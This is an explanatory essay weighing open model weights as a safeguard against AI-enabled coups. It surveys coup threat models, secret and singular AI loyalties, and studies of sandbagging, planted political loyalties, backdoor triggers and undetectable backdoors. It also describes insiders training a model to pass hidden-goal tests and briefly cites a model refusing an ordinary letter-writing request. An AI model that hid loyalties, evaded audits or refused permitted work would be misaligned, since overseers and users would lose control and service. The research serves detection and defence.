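# Open weights as a safeguard against AI-enabled power grabs

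## What are open weights, and what is an AI-enabled power grab?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run. An AI-enabled power grab happens when a small group uses AI to seize illegitimate, decisive control over a country or the world. Some people argue that publishing capable models guards against a power grab, because no company, government or faction can then keep the technology to itself. Others answer that published models are too weak to stop a leader, let would-be autocrats avoid a vendor's limits, and spread dangerous capabilities that can't be recalled. Much of the dispute depends on what people can do with a model they hold, and on how AI might let a few people take over a state.

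### Weights and the ways of releasing them

A model's weights are the numbers that make it up. During training, a developer adjusts these numbers using vast amounts of text and other data, until the calculation they define gives useful answers to questions. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The resulting weights are stored in files that cost very little to copy, and anyone who has a copy has the model.

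Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented computers without sending any data to the developer. They can study its internal calculations as well as its answers. They can fine-tune it (train it on additional data), for example to handle a minority language or draft legal documents. They can also pass on copies, altered or not.

Anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's guardrails, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. They can fine-tune the model to stop refusing and run it without the filters. The developer can't take a release back. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which deters casual users, but a motivated person will find a copy or will have kept one. If the developer later discovers a flaw and publishes a corrected version,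 nobody has to install it.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service or its partners. Some closed models have no outside users. Others are available through an app or an interface that lets customers' software send requests, and some developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. In all these arrangements, the developer can monitor use, change the model for everyone at once, and cut a customer off.

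People often call downloadable models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it, and a fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights. Meta's Llama models meet neither standard, since Meta attaches restrictive licence terms and publishes the code for running the models but not for training them. The research project BigScience came closer with BLOOM, releasing weights, data and code under some limits on use. The difference matters to anyone who suspects that a developer has tampered with a model, because an open-weight release includes the trained model but no record of how the developer trained it.

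### Why seizing power has taken many people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, describes in detail how a power grab might work. It starts from the premise that even dictators rely on other people, for reasons the history of coups explains.

In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes the two main kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers use troops to take over the state. In an executive coup, a legitimate head of state removes the checks on their power one by one, for instance by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. His main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

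A few soldiers can carry out a military coup if the rest of the army goes along with it. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power*, which Davidson summarised for Filan, that soldiers do not want to fight one another and want to be on the winning side, so each obeys whomever they expect the rest to obey. Plotters therefore capture the radio station, announce that the army is with them, and rely on nobody contradicting the announcement. Some call the senior generals to a meeting and declare that everyone present has already agreed.

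Plotters mostly need other people to acquiesce, and people can refuse. Military coups are so rare in mature democracies in large part because soldiers there expect one another to uphold the constitution. Governing after a coup takes more active help. Davidson mentioned a military regime in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic government because discontent had spread through so much of society. Leaders who attempt an executive coup also need officials to carry out their policies and supporters to defend them, so they need justifications that those people can accept.

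Sufficiently advanced AI could remove the need for cooperation at each of these points. Autonomous weapons would replace the soldiers who might refuse an order. AI systems could do the work of civil servants who object to a surveillance programme, and strikes would lose their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could then replace the allies who had helped them take power.

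All this assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues roughly calculate how much labour such AI would supply. By 2030, the largest AI company might have chips capable of about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI needed as much computation as a brain to do the same work, those chips could run between one million and ten billion simulated workers. The result depends heavily on that assumption, but even the low estimate is a million workers whom nobody would have to persuade to cooperate.

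### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues trace the danger to three conditions, which they call singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access. "Loyalty" here refers to a system's behavior, not to any feelings.

Singular loyalty is an AI system's open obedience to one leader rather than to law or an institution. It could arise without anyone proposing a dictatorship. In one scenario from the report, an army buys robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival country rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In another scenario, a company builds AI engineers that follow any legal instruction, after managers reject wider ethical limits as bad for productivity. Those engineers will follow an instruction to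 hide a loyalty in the next model if no law forbids it.

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than those it appears to serve. Davidson and colleagues compare such a system to a human spy, except that a single compromised model can supply a whole workforce. Models can also pass the loyalty on to their successors. For example, a chief executive could tell the company's AI researchers to build it into the next model. That model would help design its successor and hide the same loyalty there, and eventually a descendant could end up in the army's equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but how well outsiders could detect a secret loyalty is a separate technical question.

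Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI capabilities far stronger than anyone else's. Rising costs could reduce the number of companies at the frontier, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security. Automated AI research could then turn a small lead into a very large one. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. In that case, a competitor four months behind would be about as far back as GPT-2 was from ChatGPT. Access could also narrow inside the leading company. Developers already use new models internally for months before release, and some employees work with versions that have few guardrails. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to restrict employees' access as capabilities become more dangerous, though the restrictions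 may not apply to chief executives and senior officials.

The case for open weights rests mainly on the danger of exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues write that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, because "different actors could keep each other in check". They therefore advise developers to share capabilities with several independent parties.

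The three conditions also reinforce one another. A head of state with the best AI advisor could ask it how to get obedient weapons past the legislature. A secretly loyal model could help its hidden master fully and everyone else slightly less well, creating exclusive access even in a country where everyone used the same model.

### The routes to a coup

The most direct route is a flawed command structure in military AI. If autonomous weapons answer to one person, that person can order a coup and there are no soldiers to refuse. Armies understand why command structures matter, but a head of state often has a formal claim to command, and a war scare can rush deployment. The alternative is also hard to design, because a weapon that refuses illegal orders has to judge what is illegal, and many people will not want to leave that to a machine. A would-be dictator would not need every weapon, either.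 Davidson suggested to Filan that a loyal tenth might be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, an argument that extends Singh's account of coups to machines.

Secretly loyal military systems would give control of the same force to someone outside the chain of command, most plausibly at an AI developer. Armies vet what they buy, but this may come too late if the developer's own AI systems already have a hidden loyalty and try to get the product through its tests. Buying from several contractors is only a partial safeguard, because they may all use the same leading model to design their weapons.

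An attacker could also hack military AI that has a sound command structure and no hidden loyalty, disabling some systems and taking control of others. Davidson and colleagues argue that breaking into enough of them at once is less far-fetched than it sounds, because one company's AI might have designed most of the systems in a hurry, using much of the same software. A few flaws would then give the attacker access to most of them.

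A rapid, secret build-up of force would work even if the army had not automated anything. Raising a private army now takes many people and a long time, so others notice. With AI to design the weapons and robots to make them, a small group could move faster and without workers who might alert the authorities. A head of state might pass the force off as a personal guard, while a company might build up ordinary industrial capacity and convert it later. This route requires more advanced technology than the others. Davidson told Filan that a version with automated factories and radically new weapons depends on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence.

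AI could assist a conventional coup without any robots. It could also assist democratic backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually dismantles checks on their power. A leader could use AI to plan political strategy, write propaganda, monitor opponents and search a constitution for loopholes. This route is the closest to ordinary politics. Davidson named Hungary as a recent case of backsliding, and it did not depend on advanced AI.

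### Who might attempt it

Different perpetrators would favour different routes. The leadership of an AI lab has the strongest models by default but no lawful authority over an army. It would have to hide any loyalty it built into its products, perhaps for years. Davidson told Filan that someone might invent a better test long after a model's release, run it on stored weights and expose the plot.

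A head of state or a military faction, by contrast, has authority over soldiers and officials but must get AI from somebody else. Secrecy matters less to them, because a president can publicly demand obedient systems and call the demand legitimate.

A group of insiders at a lab might act without its leaders' knowledge. Davidson imagined that the staff who shape a model's behaviour late in training might add a step without ever reporting it. If they could also read the code their colleagues use to test for hidden goals, they could train the model to pass those tests. Such a group would depend heavily on remaining undiscovered, because it would neither hold government office nor control the company.

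In one of the report's short scenarios, a government merges its country's AI projects for national security reasons and restricts the most dangerous capabilities, but the president and a few senior officials keep the best hacking tools for themselves. Meanwhile, the army replaces more and more soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president's plans, he hacks many of the robots at once, disables some, uses the others to impose martial law, and then dissolves the legislature. In this scenario, the restriction kept the tools away from both terrorists and anyone who could have resisted the president.

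### How plausible is it?

*AI-Enabled Coups* analyses a potential threat rather than observed events. Davidson and colleagues consider AI far more capable than that of April 2025, and they make no claim about how many people would want to use it to seize power. When Filan asked Davidson for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, he said 10 per cent but called the number "very made up". The estimate is therefore useful mainly as a sign that he takes the risk seriously. He reasoned that at least two steps each seemed less likely than not: someone would have to decide to do something egregious, and the attempt would have to succeed. He put each at perhaps 40 per cent, which gives 16 per cent for both, and added that the total might be higher because a company and a president offer separate routes.

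Filan questioned why AI companies should be different from arms manufacturers, which have long supplied the weapons that armies depend on. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its weapons to stage a coup, but answered that these companies face two obstacles. They need soldiers to operate the weapons, and the military trains those soldiers and instills their commitment to the rule of law. Armies also buy from several companies, which would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and having only one, two or three leading AI developers would weaken the check that suppliers place on one another.

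The answer works only if both changes happen, and Davidson conceded a further difficulty. A company's general-purpose model would probably not control drones directly. It would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems and keep secret control of them all, despite scrutiny from military reviewers who already worry about foreign sabotage. Davidson thought this might be impossible. This substantially weakens the case for coups by companies, but it does much less to rule out an executive coup. A president who can openly command obedient weapons doesn't need hidden control, and heads of state, unlike arms makers, have often seized power before.

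## How is wide access to model weights supposed to prevent a power grab?

Open weights are supposed to prevent a power grab mainly by preventing exclusive access to capable AI. If developers publish the weights of capable models, people who might resist a power grab can have AI comparable to that of the people attempting one.

### The argument step by step

Advocates rarely set out every step between that idea and a policy of publishing weights. The full argument needs at least six premises:

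1. A small group can seize power with AI only if its AI is far stronger than the AI available to those who might resist.
2. Publishing weights gives many independent parties models close in capability to the strongest.
3. Those parties have the chips, energy, money, organisation and authority or force to put the models to use.
4. They would recognise a power grab in time, and enough of them would resist it rather than join it.
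5. Nobody can take the models away from them first.
6. The harm that people do with published models is smaller than the harm that publication prevents.

Therefore, developers should publish the weights of capable models.

If the first five premises are true, publishing a model's weights makes a power grab harder. The sixth premise concerns the harm that publication could do. Someone could accept the first five and still oppose publishing a model that would help terrorists make a pathogen.

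Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai gave an early defence of premise 1 in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, since nobody can guarantee that people will never use it for harm. A regulator who wants such a guarantee has to keep the public away from the weights and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The company's employees still have the full model and can use it to build better ones, so their advantage grows. Howard expected people who crave power to seek positions in those companies, or in the government departments that make the decisions. He warned that groups with full access "could become more powerful than any state".

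Howard's reasoning explains how unequal access could give a small group enough power to take over. Premise 1 also requires that a group could not take over without unequal access. The coups in Dahomey and Ghana count against this, because a few soldiers took power there without any AI.

Part of Premise 2 can be measured. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. Whether that is close enough depends on how fast AI is improving and how much stronger the labs' unreleased models are.

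The resources in premise 3 are harder to spread than the weights. Howard suggested in 2023 that gamers could pool their graphics cards to train models, as volunteers had already done for scientific computing projects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, raises a harder problem in his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He imagines a self-improving AI system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's chips. He proposes that Meta, other frontier labs and cloud companies build enough computing capacity to keep up, and devote most of it to individual users' goals. In that scenario, a few very large companies would hold the leader in check, and people who had only downloaded a model would contribute little.

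Advocates have said least about premise 4. Howard reasons that most people are not criminals and would use powerful models to create and protect. That may be true, but if Singh is right about how soldiers choose sides, they might go along with a coup even if they all opposed it and had excellent AI. AI could help them learn what their colleagues think, but it could also help the plotters convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded.

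Premise 5 has the best support, because developers cannot recall a published model. A government could still seize the computers people run it on.

### Four ways open weights might help

Advocates most often argue that wide access would give rivals comparable capabilities. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would decide more fairly than they do now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking. One person with superhuman skill could break into almost any system, but if everyone had that skill, owners could find and repair the flaws. The hacking example applies directly to a coup in which an attacker hacks an army's robots. The courtroom example is less helpful, because lawyers balance one another only while both sides accept the judge's ruling, and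 the leader of a coup does not.

Another safeguard is that nobody can withdraw access to weights people have already downloaded. In the summer of 2026, a dispute over a security vulnerability led to US export controls that forced two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. A government that wanted to disarm its opponents could try something similar with any closed model they used, but not with weights already stored on thousands of computers. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, points out in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that the power to revoke access comes from a vendor's contract with its customers. That power therefore does not extend to people who run their own copies. This protection covers models that a developer has already published, but does not oblige the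 developer to publish its next one.

Outsiders who have the weights can also inspect the model. Howard quotes researchers at Stanford and Princeton who argued that security flaws are easier to find in open models because experts in many fields can examine them. A secret loyalty may be harder to find than an accidental flaw, because whoever planted it can try to defeat the tests. Outsiders can also inspect only published models, and conspirators have good reason to keep theirs unpublished.

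Finally, people who run a model themselves can have an AI that answers to them rather than to a company. Howard feared that whoever controlled the model through which people get their information could "shape what people believe". Zuckerberg wants each person's AI agent to share that person's goals, and complains that a model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents because it judged standardised testing unethical. But his main proposal is an agent that Meta provides as a service, with a private mode in which even Meta can't see the user's information. That privacy would not stop Meta from changing or withdrawing the agent, so a downloaded model gives its user firmer control. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* (2026) notes that he promises everyone access to advanced AI but stops short of calling for everyone to be free to develop it.

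### How the idea developed

The hope of spreading AI widely goes back at least to the founding of OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. Its founders wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The word "safely" appears in the press release reprinted in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and in the extract in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), but not in the version now on OpenAI's website. The founders strongly encouraged researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, but did not promise to publish trained models. A headline in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) already described the project as open-sourcing AI "to prevent an AI superpower takeover".

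By 2023 the argument was about law, because policymakers were considering strict rules, including licences, for developers of the most powerful models. In May, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of a technology have historically come from the people who control it. Howard's own essay, published in July, began as a critique of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed such rules. Many of its authors had connections to OpenAI or Google. Howard thought society had time to work out a response, and cited a forecast of a less than 1 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2043. Three years later, Zuckerberg expected people to be using superintelligence within the next few years.

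Zuckerberg argued in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" (2024) that open source would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). At the time, Meta was opening more of its best models than most large rivals were.

Meta's policy has changed more than once since then. By July 2025 it had become more cautious about open release. In April 2026 it announced Muse Spark as a closed model, TechCentral.ie reported. On 10 August 2026, the day Zuckerberg published his essay, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models designed to run on a laptop. It also promised to publish a version of the more capable Muse Spark 1.2 in the following weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta trained Glimmer by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, in this case the closed Muse Spark. Nolan (2026),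 in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic. Commercial motives are easy to miss in the essay. The marketing news site PPC Land found the phrase "balance of power" 23 times and no mention of advertising, Meta's main business.

These reversals weaken premise 2. People who rely on open models to check a leader cannot make a developer publish its next model, and a developer can release a small model while withholding the larger one used to train it. Zuckerberg has since given Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, so future openness will depend on the board's judgement as well as his.

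Other suppliers have made open weights less dependent on Meta. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019. Krikorian names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot as developers of frontier-class open models. All but Mistral are Chinese, so people elsewhere who want an alternative to the leading American labs often depend on companies under another powerful government.

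### The industry letter of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, much of the American technology industry publicly supported open weights. NVIDIA and Microsoft both host the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), reads it as an attempt to dissuade the US government from banning or limiting open models on safety grounds.

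Most of the letter is about business and security. The signatories argue that open weights let companies and public institutions use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, encourage competition among developers and cloud providers, and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. They also argue that defenders need models comparable to those of cyberattackers. They ask for wider access to computing power, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models, and they want policymakers to treat distillation as a legitimate technique. They admit that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace.

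The signatories write that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", components whose breakdown would disable everything that depends on them. Closed models can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. The same concern applies to armies whose weapons share much of their software. But a popular open model can also be a single point of failure, because every organisation that builds on it shares its flaws.

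The signatories do not discuss coups, military command or hidden loyalties. Three weeks earlier, Konwinski (2026) came closer to the political argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He warned that an institution that controls access to the frontier can begin to see itself as the governor of the technology, and added that "good intentions are not a governance system".

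The number of signatories grew over time. NVIDIA's copy lists 25 organisations, among them Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, Axios reported. Willison put the total at 235 on 2 August, and a later copy on Microsoft's website has about 270 names, including Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights.

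Many of the signatories stand to gain. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who wants to run a model. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power, and companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI charge for running open models for customers. Software companies that pay for AI would like it to be cheaper, and investors own shares in many of these businesses. Krikorian, whose organisation signed, cites a Mozilla report that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4 per cent of the money, a gap he calls "the prize".

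The signatories may still be right, but for these reasons their number is weak evidence that open weights protect against tyranny. The letter makes a request to the government and doesn't commit any company to publishing anything, so the signatures of OpenAI and Google add little, even though both companies depend on selling access to closed models.

### Where the argument applies

The table sets the four mechanisms against the three risk factors that Davidson and colleagues identified.

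| Mechanism | Singular loyalty | Secret loyalty | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals gain comparable capabilities | Weak: opponents get better tools, but the ruler's weapons still obey the ruler | Partial: buyers can use a different model to check a suspect one's work | Main target, if the lag is short and rivals have enough resources |
| Nobody can withdraw access | Weak: opponents keep their models, and so does the ruler | Weak: outsiders can test stored copies again as methods improve | Strong for published models, absent for unreleased ones |
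| Outsiders can inspect the model | Empty: the obedience is open, so there is nothing to uncover | Main target, if the tests work and the developer has published the model | Weak: outsiders learn how capable the published models are |
| Users own an AI that answers to them | Weak: citizens get independent advice but no command over troops | Partial: users can avoid a suspect service, though their own model may also be compromised | Partial: citizens get useful help, but from weaker models than the leader's |

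The argument for open weights is strongest against exclusive access. It also applies to secret loyalties, because outsiders can inspect published weights for them. Open weights do very little against singular loyalty. If the AI systems that replace soldiers openly obey the president, publishing a language model does not change whom they obey. A legislature could write a better chain of command into law, and military engineers could build weapons that refuse unlawful orders, but neither requires publishing weights.

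Zuckerberg's answer to government tyranny is for individuals to have their own superintelligent agents, with strong privacy and few restrictions. But to stop terrorists and criminals, he relies on the police and the military having more computing power and, in some cases, better models. He also proposes that labs give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that its engineers can repair critical systems before the public gets access. A president who turned against the constitution would have all these advantages. Zuckerberg wants a state that can overpower any group of criminals but that citizens can still restrain, and he does not explain how wider access to AI would achieve both.

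Open weights can even help such a president. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the US government can run the gpt-oss models on classified networks with no internet connection, without having a relationship with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy. If officials used the models to plan a purge of the courts, OpenAI could not cut them off.

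## Can outsiders find hidden loyalties by inspecting a model's weights?

Publishing a model's weights protects people from a secret loyalty only if somebody can find the loyalty by inspecting them. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by training hidden behaviours into models and challenging people or AI agents to discover them. The auditors have done best when they could read the training data or already knew roughly what to look for. When they had only the model and no hint of what to look for, they have often missed the hidden behaviour or reported one in a model that had none.

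*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a range of secret loyalties from narrow to broad. A model with a narrow loyalty might respond to one phrase with one fixed action. A model with a broad loyalty would look in every conversation for a chance to help its beneficiary, then choose how to act. Researchers have built only narrow loyalties, and nobody knows whether current methods could produce a broad one. Davidson and colleagues worry about plots in which a model hides its loyalty in its successors and in military equipment. Those plots need something closer to a broad loyalty, so the experiments so far provide only indirect evidence about them.

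### What the weights show and what they leave out

The vendor of a closed model can limit how many prompts a customer sends, and might notice an audit. Someone who has the weights can run as many tests as their computers allow, in private. They can also get around the chat format, for instance by writing the start of the model's answer or making the model write the user's side of the conversation, both of which a vendor can block.

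Auditors with the weights can also read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates between the prompt and the answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers, such as one that accompanies false statements. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, some of which people can interpret. Auditors can also steer the model by adding numbers to its activations, or fine-tune it and watch what changes.

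Most open-weight releases leave out the training records. These could show which examples taught a model to favour someone, who added them and when. The weights also don't include the software that runs the model, which an attacker can tamper with separately. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats such tampering as ordinary malware, which existing security scanners look for.

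### Two auditing games

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. For example, that system gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then had three days to investigate the model.

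Three teams had both the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts to the model, and failed. Because the successful teams had both advantages, the game doesn't show how much the weights alone helped. The data was certainly useful, because teams could search it and find invented documents that explicitly described the scoring flaws. People who download an open-weight model usually don't get such documents.

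The UK AI Security Institute and its partners set auditors a harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditing team spent 160 person-hours prompting the models and reading their activations, and classified one of the five correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and accused all three honest ones. After another 80 person-hours, in which the auditors could also fine-tune the models, they classified two correctly.

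Fine-tuning was much better at removing the behaviour than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every underperforming model to full performance. It also improved some of the honest models, so the auditors couldn't treat improvement as proof that a model had been underperforming. Anyone with the weights might therefore be able to repair a model without knowing whether it needed repair. A secret loyalty would be harder to remove this way. Training on tasks where the models already performed honestly did not fix the underperformance elsewhere, and an auditor who doesn't know when a loyalty activates can't write the right training example.

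### Experiments with planted loyalties

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) altered three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to be loyal to a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the altered models encouraged the user to act. They did so in about 70 per cent of the relevant test conversations, and in at most 1 per cent where the beneficiary was a different politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

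Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models using five methods, varying how much the auditor knew. The auditor found nothing when it knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when it also knew what kind of conversation would activate the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful combination of method and model worked in 17 per cent of attempts. An auditor could in principle test every plausible beneficiary in every plausible situation, but the number of combinations soon makes this impractical.

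Reading the training data was more productive. Lamerton and Roger gave an AI monitor 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and asked it to rate how worrying each conversation was. In a set where one conversation in eight promoted the loyalty, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of those were planted. In a set where about one in 32 promoted it, three got the highest rating, and one of those was planted. These samples are tiny, but a single suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation. A careful attacker might still evade this check, because other researchers have shown that innocent-looking data can pass on behavioural traits.

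Lamerton and Roger did not examine the models' activations, so their results don't show how much the weights would have helped. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared methods directly. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten final guesses each time and succeeded if any of them was right.

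With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models and hindered with others. With sparse autoencoders, the investigator detected one behaviour, a hidden hostility to AI regulation, in eight of 16 runs, up from one. But on the models most strongly trained not to confess, the activation tools did three to four percentage points worse than chat alone. Some of them produced so many false leads that the investigator stopped following better ones.

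Sheshadri and colleagues call their best tool "black-box" because it doesn't look inside the model, but open weights still make it easier to use. A vendor can refuse to let customers have the model continue raw text, while anyone with the weights can do so freely. The experiment therefore supports open weights, though mainly because they allow unrestricted testing. It may understate what auditors can now achieve, since the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. On the other hand, fine-tuning a model for one narrow behaviour may leave clearer traces than instilling a loyalty throughout its training.

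### Searching for triggers

Many hidden behaviours depend on a trigger, which is a phrase or situation that switches them on. Security researchers call a hidden behaviour with a trigger a backdoor. Backdoor detection is a more developed field than loyalty detection, and access to the weights clearly matters for it.

Microsoft's scanner first prompts a model with the markers that normally structure a chat, which can make the model repeat fragments of its training data. Models with backdoors tend to repeat the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner picks out suspicious phrases from these fragments, then checks whether each one draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. This works without prior knowledge of what the backdoor does, but it requires the model's files, so the scanner can't check a model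 available only through a service.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response to a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), which is small compared with leading models.

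*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) put auditors in the position of an outsider with a published model. They had the weights and knew what kind of behaviour worried them, but had no training data and no clean copy for comparison. Across roughly 800 backdoored models, with between one billion and 70 billion parameters, the simplest method was the most successful. It tried about 24,000 words and word fragments and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, which an auditor in the field could not do. More sophisticated methods that built a trigger step by step found general ways to make the model misbehave, but never found the planted trigger.

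Some of the hidden behaviours had no trigger phrase. In one, the model became hostile whenever a conversation turned to a particular famous person, so an auditor who did not suspect that this person was the trigger would not know what to search for. Such a behaviour is closer to a political loyalty than one triggered by a secret password. Imprecise training can make it easier to detect. A behaviour meant to appear for Joe Biden also appeared for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97 per cent of tests, so an auditor could have noticed it by asking about other presidents.

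Activations can also help. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given a moment before misbehaviour and a normal moment, the probes would score the former as more suspicious more than 99 per cent of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found similarly clear signals in models that switched from English to French or German on a trigger, although the researchers already knew the triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) started with less information. On a sleeper agent whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", its method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of these phrases set off the hidden behaviour, but an auditor could use them to decide where to look.

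### Backdoors that no test can find

All these methods might fail against an attacker who uses cryptography. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied classifiers, such as one that decides whether a bank should approve a loan. A dishonest trainer hands over the classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change a few details of any application so that the classifier reverses its decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. What Goldwasser and colleagues proved depends on how much the auditor can see:

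| Auditor's access | Models covered | Assumption | What nobody can do efficiently without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist | Find a single input on which the altered and original classifiers differ |
| Weights and training data | Models trained by a method called random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard | Tell an altered model from an honest one |
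| Weights and training data | Simple networks with one hidden layer | Finding a planted pattern in a random network of links is hard | Tell an altered model from an honest one |

The most general proof supports open weights, because its guarantee applies only when the auditor can't inspect the weights. The proofs that hold even when the auditor has full access cover models far simpler than a modern language model. They are still troubling, because the trainer uses the right algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so even an auditor with the complete training data would find nothing wrong with it.

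Later work has extended the limit to deeper networks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a trainer can hide a backdoor so that even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. The proof requires networks that begin with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which is very different from making a language model favour a president. Bogdanov and colleagues note that other researchers have designed undetectable backdoors for language models, but with cryptographic tools that are still far too inefficient for practical use.

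The results are more encouraging when an attacker works only through training examples. Such an attacker labels examples to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that because training can learn the rule from those labels, an auditor with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can repeat the process and recover it. A rule too hard for the auditor to learn would also have been too hard for the attacker to teach. Experiments on four language models found no backdoor that both worked and resisted recovery.

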